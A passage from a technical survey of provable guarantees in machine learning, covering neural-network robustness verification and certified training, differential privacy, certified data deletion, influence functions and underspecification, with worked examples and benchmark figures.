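The computation required grows with the number of patterns. Ten examples with two inputs each allow up to 20 patterns, but 100 examples with ten inputs each allow up to about four trillion. For a fixed number of inputs, the count grows polynomially with the number of examples, but the exponent increases with the number of inputs. The hardness theorems suggest that no method can avoid such growth in every case. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives convex programmes for certain two- and three-layer convolutional networks that can be solved in time polynomial in all dimensions of the problem. Each filter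 sees only a small patch of the image, so the exponent depends on the size of the patch instead of the total number of inputs. Like the original reformulation, these programmes provide a guarantee for the training loss but not for performance on new data.

### Kernels of trained networks

A linear model may describe training better when the network has already learned good features before that training starts. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from trained networks and used each to fit 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images, up to about a million, performed better.

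Even so, these kernels did not catch up with the networks. Vyas and colleagues took a kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of images and fitted it to increasing amounts of data. Its error fell more slowly than that of a network trained on the same data. They also found that the kernel kept improving through most of training, whereas earlier work had suggested that it settles after a few passes over the data.

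Fine-tuning, which continues training a general model on a particular task, also starts from learned features. If the model stays close to its linearisation during fine-tuning, the theorems about convex problems and shortest solutions apply to that stage. They do not apply to the earlier training that produced the features, during which the kernel changed.

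## Proving properties of trained networks with convex relaxations, 2014 to 2026

The results about networks so far concern training or average performance. A guarantee for every input concerns a trained network with fixed weights. Researchers usually start from one input and ask whether any change within stated limits can alter the network's answer. This question became pressing around 2014, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers misread photographs. Researchers proposed many defences against these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, but stronger attacks often defeated the defences, which made proofs more attractive.

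### Linear classifiers can be fragile

For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Suppose each coordinate of the input x may change by at most ε. A change δ moves the score w·x + b by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, and no term can exceed ε|wᵢ| in size. An attacker reaches this limit in every coordinate at once by moving each one against the sign of its weight. The lowest score that any allowed change can produce is therefore

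w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … ).

A linear classifier whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01 gives a score of 0.8 to an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The absolute weights add up to 100, so changing each pixel by 0.01 can lower the score by 1 and reverse the answer. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because they mostly cancel out. The classifier is fragile, but its limit is known exactly: no change below 0.008 per pixel can reverse the answer, and a change just above 0.008 can.

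Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable to small input changes for much the same reason as linear classifiers, since they behave almost linearly over short distances. Unlike a linear classifier, a network has no simple formula for the smallest input change that would alter its classification.

### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are active, so linear programming can then find its lowest score. But if the allowed changes to the input can switch 100 units on or off, there could be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns to examine. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete.

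A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows where the hardness comes from. It turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which is itself NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle lists clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. One way to build the network is as follows:

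- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- Each clause becomes one ReLU unit. For the clause above, max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
- Two more units per variable compute max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − ½), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. This rules out half-true answers.

One output sums the clause units, and another sums the expressions for the variables. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some allowed input makes both outputs zero, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

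Katz and colleagues tested their solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units, which makes it about ten times larger than the networks earlier tools could analyse. The solver verified some properties in seconds, took days on others, and never finished on some.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

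A convex relaxation avoids the search through patterns by solving an easier problem that contains the original one. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Instead of requiring the output h to equal max(0, z), the relaxation allows every h that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains this part of the ReLU's graph. For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper edge is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the relaxation allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is exactly linear and needs no relaxation.

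Replacing every undecided unit with a triangle makes it possible to minimise the right class's score minus another class's score with a linear programme. The real network satisfies all the relaxed conditions, so the true minimum can't be lower than the relaxed one. If the relaxed minimum is positive for every other class, no allowed change to the input can alter the network's answer. If it is negative for some class, the result is inconclusive, because the minimum may come from values the real network can't produce.

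The slack in the triangles can grow from layer to layer. For example, 2·max(0, x) − max(0, 2x) is 0 for every x, but for x between −1 and 1 the relaxation allows any value from −1 to 1, because it constrains each unit separately. At x = 0, the first unit can output 0.5 while the second outputs 0, or the first can output 0 while the second outputs 1. If the result is doubled and fed into another copy of the same two units, the copy always receives 0, but the relaxation has to allow for inputs from −2 to 2, which doubles the slack. After ten such stages, the bounds are −1,024 and 1,024, and the true output is still 0.

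### Training for the certificate

In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter got around the problem of loose bounds by using the dual of the relaxed problem. By weak duality, any permitted choice of the dual variables gives a valid lower bound, and one backward pass through the network supplies a reasonable choice. The resulting bound is quick to compute and has a gradient with respect to the weights, so the network can be trained to minimise a loss based on the worst case that the bound allows. This training produces weights for which the relaxation is fairly tight.

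In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The rows below show a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each after different kinds of training. The last three columns estimate the share of test images that the network gets wrong after the worst change of at most ε per pixel. An attack finds only some of these images, so it underestimates the share, while the relaxations overestimate it.

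| Training | ε | Ordinary error | Found by attack | Exact solution of the relaxation | Wong and Kolter's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

Certified training reduces the upper bound at ε = 0.1 from over 60% to about 17%, but the resulting network has roughly twice the ordinary error of a normally trained one. At ε = 0.4 the bound is tight, but the network is nearly useless.

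### The convex relaxation barrier

Wong and Kolter's backward pass does not find the best dual variables, so a better solver might have closed the gap for ordinary networks. Salman and colleagues tested this. They first proved that a large family of verifiers, using either the relaxed problem or its dual, cannot give tighter bounds than the exact solution of the triangle relaxation. Then they computed that solution by solving two linear programmes for every hidden unit, one for its lower limit and one for its upper. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

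The exact solution of the relaxation was only modestly better. For the normally trained network in the table, it lowered the bound from 75.85% to 65.70%. An exact verifier given an hour per image placed the true figure between 20.43% and 48.67%, so the relaxation's bound is at least 17 percentage points too high, and the weakness of the attack can't explain the whole gap. For ten images from each data set, the group also compared the largest change that each method could certify as harmless with the smallest change that an attack needed. On MNIST, the attack needed a change 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one for networks without certified training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the ratio was 1.5 to 2 for all networks.

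The convex relaxation barrier may matter less for training networks than for checking existing ones. Salman and colleagues cite work on interval bound propagation, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. These bounds are usually looser than those of the triangle relaxation, but networks trained using them reached the best certified accuracy at the time.

The barrier also applies only to relaxations that treat the input of each ReLU as a single number. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it by relaxing a unit together with all the inputs that feed into it, and so verifies more properties. This approach is still limited, because finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is as hard as exact verification.

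### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound verifiers combine relaxation with exact search. They pick an undecided unit and treat z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, because the unit is linear in each. If the relaxation proves the property in a case, that case is finished; otherwise the verifier splits another unit. In the ten-stage example, the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 make the first two units linear, and their combined output is then exactly 0. No later unit is undecided, so the two cases give the exact answer instead of bounds of ±1,024. In the worst case, each further split doubles the number of cases.

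To bound each case quickly, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, mostly avoids solving linear programmes. It draws one straight line above each undecided ReLU and one below it, then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the bound is a linear function of the input. The formula for linear classifiers gives the exact minimum of that function. The lower line may have any slope α between 0 and 1, so the verifier adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Further variables, β, account for the conditions that come from splitting. These computations run in parallel on graphics processors.

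Ladner and colleagues show what the time limits still cost. They describe six image networks from a recent method of certified training, with 10,000 test images for each. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, the results for two of the networks were:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
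| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but there are enough undecided images that it might be the more robust of the two. For changes of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the best certified accuracy among these networks was 35.49%.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

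Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition with common hardware and file formats. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. A year later the competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

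| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The turn advice obeys a rule throughout a region of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | A Lyapunov condition holds throughout a region | 80 of 80 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | The class survives changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The class survives small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
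| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class survives changes of 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu problems that once took days now have a time limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved all of them. In 47 of the 186 cases, the network violated the property being checked. The quadrotor benchmark extends Lyapunov's method to a nonlinear controller. One network controls the quadrotor, another serves as the Lyapunov function, and a third approximates the physics. A proof therefore applies to the approximate physics, and whether it also applies to a real quadrotor depends on how accurate the third network is.

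Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A network with 138 million parameters can be easy to verify if the allowed input changes switch few of its units on or off. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many parameters, but they multiply intermediate values together and contain curved functions, so fixing which ReLUs are active does not make them linear. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed the images that a simple method could verify, so the success rate of 123 out of 200 applies only to hard cases. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Language models use the same basic architecture at a far larger scale.

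Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers, because its designers excluded most problems with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

Verifiers give wrong answers often enough to matter. The scoring recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. It recorded none for Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved problems and whose developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition does not yet require a checkable record of each proof, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Many verifiers also model the network in exact arithmetic, while the network itself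 runs with rounding, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold for the running system.

### Networks that are convex in their inputs

Another approach is to design the network so that a certificate is easy to compute. An input-convex network outputs a single number g(x) that is a convex function of the input x. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) explains the construction. Weights in the first layer and on direct connections from the input to later layers may have either sign, but all other weights between layers must be nonnegative. The output is then convex because adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function, since ReLU is convex and never decreases. The training objective is still not convex in the weights.

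Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use such a network to protect one class of two. An input belongs to the protected class, such as malware, if g(x) > 0. The tangent inequality gives g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ, so if no coordinate changes by as much as

g(x)/(sum of the absolute components of ∇g(x)),

the input remains in the protected class. This is the formula for a linear classifier with the gradient in place of the weights. For g(x) = x² − 1 and x = 3 it gives 8/6, or about 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2. For the other class the inequality gives no certificate, because it limits g only from below. That is acceptable if attackers have only one aim: authors of malware want it to pass as harmless, and rarely the reverse.

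Computing the certificate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On images made from the bytes of malware files, this took about 0.003 seconds per file, compared with about six seconds for α,β-CROWN to check one property. The version of the formula that measures a change by the sum of all its parts certifies how many bytes an attacker may alter. Its limits were about a hundred times larger than those from randomised smoothing, which the next heading covers, and the network's ordinary accuracy was 97.9%. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that the byte limits have little immediate practical value, since an attacker can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes without altering what the program does. Under the other measures of change, the certified limits were comparable to those of rival methods but not the largest.

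The inputs that such a classifier puts in the unprotected class, those with g(x) ≤ 0, must form a convex set. No input-convex network can therefore put −1 and 1 in the unprotected class and 0 in the protected one. Adding |x| as a fixed feature solves this case, because g can then be ½ − |x|, which is linear in that feature. Pfrommer and colleagues used features of this kind to distinguish cats from dogs with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

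Representation was not the only problem there. Without the extra features, their network reached 73.4% accuracy on the training images, although they had shown that some input-convex network fits all of them. They list finding one as an open problem. Gagneux and colleagues point to another cost. With one hidden layer, an input-convex network can represent every convex function that an unrestricted ReLU network of the same size can, but with two hidden layers this is no longer true. In their example, with a = max(0, x₁) and b = max(0, x₂), the function

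max(0, b − a − 1) + max(0, 2a + b − 0.5)

is convex despite the negative weight on a, because whenever the first term is active, the 2a in the second outweighs it. No input-convex network with two units in each of two hidden layers can compute this function.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, needs no convexity and no access to the network's weights. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that class with probability p > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, the most likely class stays the same for every change to the input of Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is about 1.16. Because p is estimated from samples, typically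 thousands per input, the certificate holds only with high probability. It applies to the averaged classifier, not the original network.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that a network has a specified property for every input in a specified set. A certificate that small pixel changes leave a photograph's predicted class unchanged does not show that the class is correct. It also doesn't cover rotations of the photograph, and each new photograph needs its own calculation. The ACAS Xu properties are broader because they cover whole regions of flight states, but engineers could write them only because the network has five inputs with known physical meanings.

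One benchmark in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, uses sentences in which users ask a chatbot whether it is human or ask it for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, took the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and asked whether the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. The best tools decided all 1,080 cases, and the property held in only 418, even though the network had been trained for robustness on these boxes.

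Even a successful proof here has narrow scope. The box may exclude rewordings that the designers did not try, and the proof does not check how the larger model converts sentences into numbers. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any sentence.

Language models in open use lack a formal property to verify. A verifier can handle infinitely many inputs at once, so the number of possible conversations is not in itself an obstacle. But someone would have to express "this reply is acceptable" as a condition on the network's outputs, and whether a sentence about a drug dose is dangerous depends on the patient and on medical facts. A second network could classify the replies, but the certificate would then be only as reliable as that network's classifications. Proposals to verify whole AI systems need such a property too. The designers of safeNLP suggest a more modest use, in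 which verified classifiers filter the inputs to a larger model. A certificate for the filter does not cover the larger model's replies to inputs that pass through it.

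## Guarantees that need a single minimum, 2002 to 2026

A strongly convex training objective has a single minimum, and one example can move that minimum only slightly. A short inequality bounds this movement. It helps determine whether a trained model would be much the same without one person's record, whether the model reveals that record, and whether its owner can remove the record later. The inequality fails for deep networks, whose training objectives have many minima.

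### How far one example can move the minimum

Let F(w) be the average loss on n examples plus the ridge penalty (μ/2)‖w‖². Suppose each example's loss is convex and its gradient has norm at most G. Then F is strongly convex, with curvature at least μ. Let w₁ be the minimizer of F, and w₂ the minimizer after replacing one example.

1. The replacement takes away one gradient of length at most G/n and adds another. It therefore changes the gradient of the objective by at most 2G/n at any point.
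2. The gradient of the new objective is zero at w₂, so the gradient of F at w₂ has length at most 2G/n.
3. Write down the strong convexity inequality for F from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₁, and add the two. Since ∇F(w₁) = 0, the result is ∇F(w₂)·(w₂ − w₁) ≥ μ‖w₂ − w₁‖².
4. The left side is at most (2G/n)‖w₂ − w₁‖. Dividing by μ‖w₂ − w₁‖ gives

‖w₂ − w₁‖ ≤ 2G/(μn).

With G = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the minimum moves by at most 0.002, regardless of the replacement or the number of parameters in the model. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) prove the bound this way for linear classifiers in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, and *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) uses it for general strongly convex losses.

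The bound can be exact, as in a model with one weight w. Each example is a number z equal to 1 or −1, with loss −zw. F has its minimum where w equals the average of the z's divided by μ. Changing one z from 1 to −1 lowers the average by 2/n and so moves the minimum by exactly 2/(μn).

Ordinary convexity would not be enough to keep the minimum from moving far when one example changes. Without the ridge penalty and with w restricted to the range from −1 to 1, the minimum is at 1 if most examples are positive and at −1 if most are negative. With 50,001 positive and 50,000 negative examples, changing one positive example to negative moves the minimum from 1 to −1.

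The bound applies to the exact minimum, which training only approaches. By the same argument, a point where the gradient of F has length g lies within g/μ of the minimum. For μ = 0.01, a gradient of length 0.00001 adds at most 0.001 to the uncertainty.

### Stability and new data

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used this insensitivity to prove a guarantee about new data. Their bound relies on uniform stability, which means that removing one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most β. For kernel methods with a ridge penalty, they prove that β is at most G²/(μn) in the notation used here, or 0.001 in the example above.

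This limits the average gap between training loss and loss on new data. If a new example replaces one of the training examples and the model is retrained, the expected loss on that example is the loss on new data before the swap and the training loss after it, because all the examples come from one source. The swap changes the loss on that example by at most 2β, so on average the training loss and the loss on new data differ by no more than 0.002.

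A bound for one particular training set is weaker. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss on new data ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

For M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.55, so the bound is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Raising μ from 0.01 to 1 reduces the term to about 0.02, but a penalty that heavy may make the model fit the training data poorly. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák later proved much tighter bounds of this kind.

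Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that a stable algorithm must make a significant number of training errors. The bound therefore cannot apply to networks that fit even random labels, like those of Zhang and colleagues.

### Privacy by adding noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can infer about a single record from a trained model. A randomised training algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

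P(the first data set gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the second gives a model in S).

At ε = 0.1, changing one record makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely, so even an attacker who knows every other record learns little about that one. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-privacy, adds a small number δ to the right side of the inequality.

Training without randomness is not private for any ε, because a changed record can produce a different model with certainty. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore train to the minimum and then add a random vector b, with probability density proportional to

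exp(−(μnε/2)‖b‖),

assuming G = 1. For both data sets to produce the same model, the two noise vectors must differ by the distance between the two minima, which is at most 2/(μn). The density then differs by a factor of at most e^ε.

The average length of this noise is 2d/(μnε) for a model with d parameters. With the numbers above and ε = 1, this length is 0.2 for 100 parameters and 2,000 for a million. Gaussian noise grows more slowly with d but gives only (ε, δ)-privacy. The formula in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) gives a standard deviation of about 0.01 per parameter for δ = 0.00001, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 for 100 parameters and 10 for a million.

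Chaudhuri and colleagues also proposed adding a random linear term to the objective before minimising it. In their experiments, this generally gave more accurate classifiers at the same ε. This method depends even more directly on a single minimum, because the proof requires each noise vector to correspond to exactly one trained model.

### Deleting an example with one Newton step

A person may ask a company to delete their data after a model has learned from it. Retraining without the data always works but can take a lot of computation. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines a standard that takes less computation to meet. A deletion is certified if the probability that it produces any given model is within a factor of e^ε of the probability that retraining without the data would produce that model.

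Their method uses the fact that the gradients of all the examples' terms add up to zero at the minimum w*. If the deleted example's term has gradient Δ there, the remaining terms have gradient −Δ. One Newton step towards their minimum gives

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where H is the Hessian of the remaining terms. Suppose the model is a single number w, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6 by minimising half the sum of squared errors. The minimum is the mean, 3. Deleting the 6 gives Δ = 3 − 6 = −3 and H = 2, so w⁻ = 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The step is exact for least squares because the objective is quadratic.

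For logistic regression, the step leaves a small error. Guo and colleagues show that if every input has length at most 1, the gradient of the summed objective after the step has length at most 1/(μ²(n − 1)). In the running example this bound is 0.1, so the model is within about 0.0001 of the retrained one.

Even a tiny error can reveal the deleted example. If only one person's record contains a certain feature, a model trained without that record has a weight of exactly zero on the feature, so any other value reveals that the record existed. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term during training to hide these errors. The size of this noise limits how much error later deletions can accumulate before the model has to be retrained.

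On LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, a classifier that supported more than 10,000 deletions was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for one that supported none. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. On handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s were much harder to delete than typical ones because they had more effect on the weights.

The LSUN classifier was a linear model that used features from a network trained on public images, and the certificate does not cover those images. Guo and colleagues suggest training the feature network with differential privacy if its training data is also private. They list deletion from models with non-convex losses as unsolved.

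*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) extends the method to logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which is still a strongly convex problem, and with as many parameters as examples. When both numbers grow a hundredfold, the error left after one Newton step falls about tenfold, and the error left after two steps falls about a thousandfold.

Deletion can also be guaranteed without convexity. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019 to divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions. To delete an example, the owner removes it from its part and retrains only that part's model. The deletion is exact for any kind of model, but each model learns from less data.

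### What changes when there are two minima

These arguments can fail even for a model with a single weight w. Let each example be a number z between −1 and 1, with loss (w² − 1)² − zw. The average loss has one minimum near w = 1 and another near w = −1, and the sign of the average z determines which is lower. Suppose 100,000 examples have z's that add up to 0.5, and one of those z's is 1. The global minimum is near 1, and gradient descent from w = 0 ends there. Removing that example changes the sum to −0.5, which moves both the global minimum and the result of gradient descent to about −1.

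The curvature at the bottom of each valley is 8, so the problem looks strongly convex near either minimum. Someone who used μ = 8 in the stability bound would predict a movement of millionths and add far too little noise to hide the actual movement of 2. A Newton step would move w by only about 0.00000125 and stay in the wrong valley. Guo and colleagues say the proof still needs a local analysis showing that the deletion does not move the model out of its local optimum.

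The valleys in this example are unusually close in depth. In large networks, a valley's depth doesn't necessarily depend on one training example, but small differences early in training can still lead to different solutions, as reordering additions did in Rahimi and Recht's examples.

Flat directions are another difficulty, because they leave the Hessian H without an inverse and the Newton step undefined. For example, at the minimum (1, 1) of (uv − 1)², H has eigenvalues 4 and 0. Networks with more parameters than their data can determine have many such directions. Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, but the Newton argument assumes a zero gradient.

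### Influence functions and their tests

The same formula serves another purpose, which is to estimate how much a training example contributed to a prediction. Dividing by n to account for the average in the objective, the change in a test example's loss after removing a training example is approximately

(1/n) ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training).

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions, a tool from 1970s statistics, to machine learning in 2017. An auditor could use them to look for the training examples behind a model's mistake without retraining the model. For strongly convex objectives, their estimates usually agree well with the results of retraining. Koh and Liang also found good agreement on a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters.

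In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this success extends to other networks. They estimated the influence of training examples, then removed the examples one at a time, briefly retraining from the existing weights after each removal. They computed the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

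On a small network for classifying irises, whose Hessian they could compute exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a ridge penalty on the weights). Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they had to add 0.001 to its eigenvalues, and the correlation fell to 0.508. In another test on the same data, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

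The next table shows results for larger networks trained with weight decay. Each result is for the test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training images.

| Network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

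Each figure covers only one test image, which is weak evidence, and the pattern has exceptions. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 had a correlation of 0.69 without weight decay, higher than with it. On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for two test images, but that comparison was doubtful. Training for two more passes on all the images changed the loss of one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

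Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from new random weights can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the old weights.
- The number added to the Hessian's eigenvalues, called damping, acts as a penalty on moving away from the old weights.
- If training had not finished, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
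- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- On large networks, software can only approximate the product with H⁻¹.

In tests on images, text and numerical data, different minima, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the disagreement. Errors from the linear approximation and the software were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Basu and colleagues retrained from the old weights, so different minima cannot explain the low correlations in their experiments. Unfinished training, however, fits their ImageNet result well.

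Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They named the quantity being estimated the proximal Bregman response function. It is the change in the weights that minimises the sum of three terms:

- a penalty for changing the network's outputs on the training data, which for squared error is proportional to the squared change,
- a term that rewards a higher loss on the example under study,
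- a penalty for moving the weights.

When this sum includes no reward for a higher loss, the current weights minimise it exactly, even if training stopped early. The usual losses are convex in the network's outputs, so replacing the Hessian with the related Gauss–Newton matrix rules out negative eigenvalues. The penalty on moving the weights then makes every eigenvalue positive, so the changed problem meets the conditions for the formula.

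In the example with two valleys, this answer describes the small movement within the valley near 1. It can help find mislabelled examples, one of the uses Bae and colleagues give. But an auditor can't learn from it whether a model trained without a particular document would still have behaved in a certain way.

Later work on large networks has mostly accepted this change of question. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss–Newton matrix on language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents Bae and colleagues' version as a remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies it to choosing data for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests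 estimates for whole groups of examples against the proximal response rather than retraining, so good scores on that test are not evidence of what retraining would do.

### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

Strong convexity also guarantees that two training runs on the same data give nearly the same model, whatever their random seeds, if both come close to the minimum. Without strong convexity, two runs can give models that match on the training data but differ elsewhere.

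Suppose a model a·x₁ + b·x₂ learns from data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the target is their common value. The settings (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both make no errors on the training set or on a test set from the same source, but on the input (1, −1) they return 1 and −1. A small ridge penalty selects a setting close to (½, ½), which returns 0. With the penalty, every run gives the same answer, but the data contain no evidence that 0 is correct.

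D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently in use. They found cases in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction.

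In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the standard test, but from 0% to 66.2% on sentences that swap subject and object, where a model must recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The standard test scores were therefore almost no help in identifying which runs had learned to use word order.

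Researchers can easily fine-tune a small model a hundred times, but repeating the full training of a leading language model would be very expensive. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outlying runs. This is some evidence that language models do not always vary as much as the BERT runs did, but the models were small and the experiment did not repeat McCoy and colleagues' test.

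Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing the exact weights they release, but the results may not hold for a model retrained with the same procedure.

### Private training without convexity

Privacy, unlike the other promises in this section, has a practical replacement for the single minimum. Martín Abadi and colleagues published it in 2016 as differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Instead of adding noise once to the final model, it adds noise at every step:

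1. Choose a random batch of examples and compute the gradient of each one separately.
2. Shorten every gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation sC in each coordinate, for a chosen number s.
4. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary gradient step.

The algorithm limits how much one example can change the sum to at most C. This limit holds whatever the shape of the objective, and the algorithm need not reach a minimum. Each step reveals a little about the examples in its batch, and standard theorems combine these privacy losses into a total ε and δ. Random batches help protect privacy because an attacker cannot know which steps used a given example.

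In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). An ε of 2 allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to 7.4, so the protection is much weaker than at ε = 0.1.

Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and s = 0.61. The batches had to be so large because of the noise, which by a rough calculation has a total length of about 19,000C over a billion parameters. The gradients in a batch can add up to at most 518,000C, and only if they all point the same way. With a batch of 5,000, the noise would always be longer than the sum of the gradients.

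The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of about the same size, and GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

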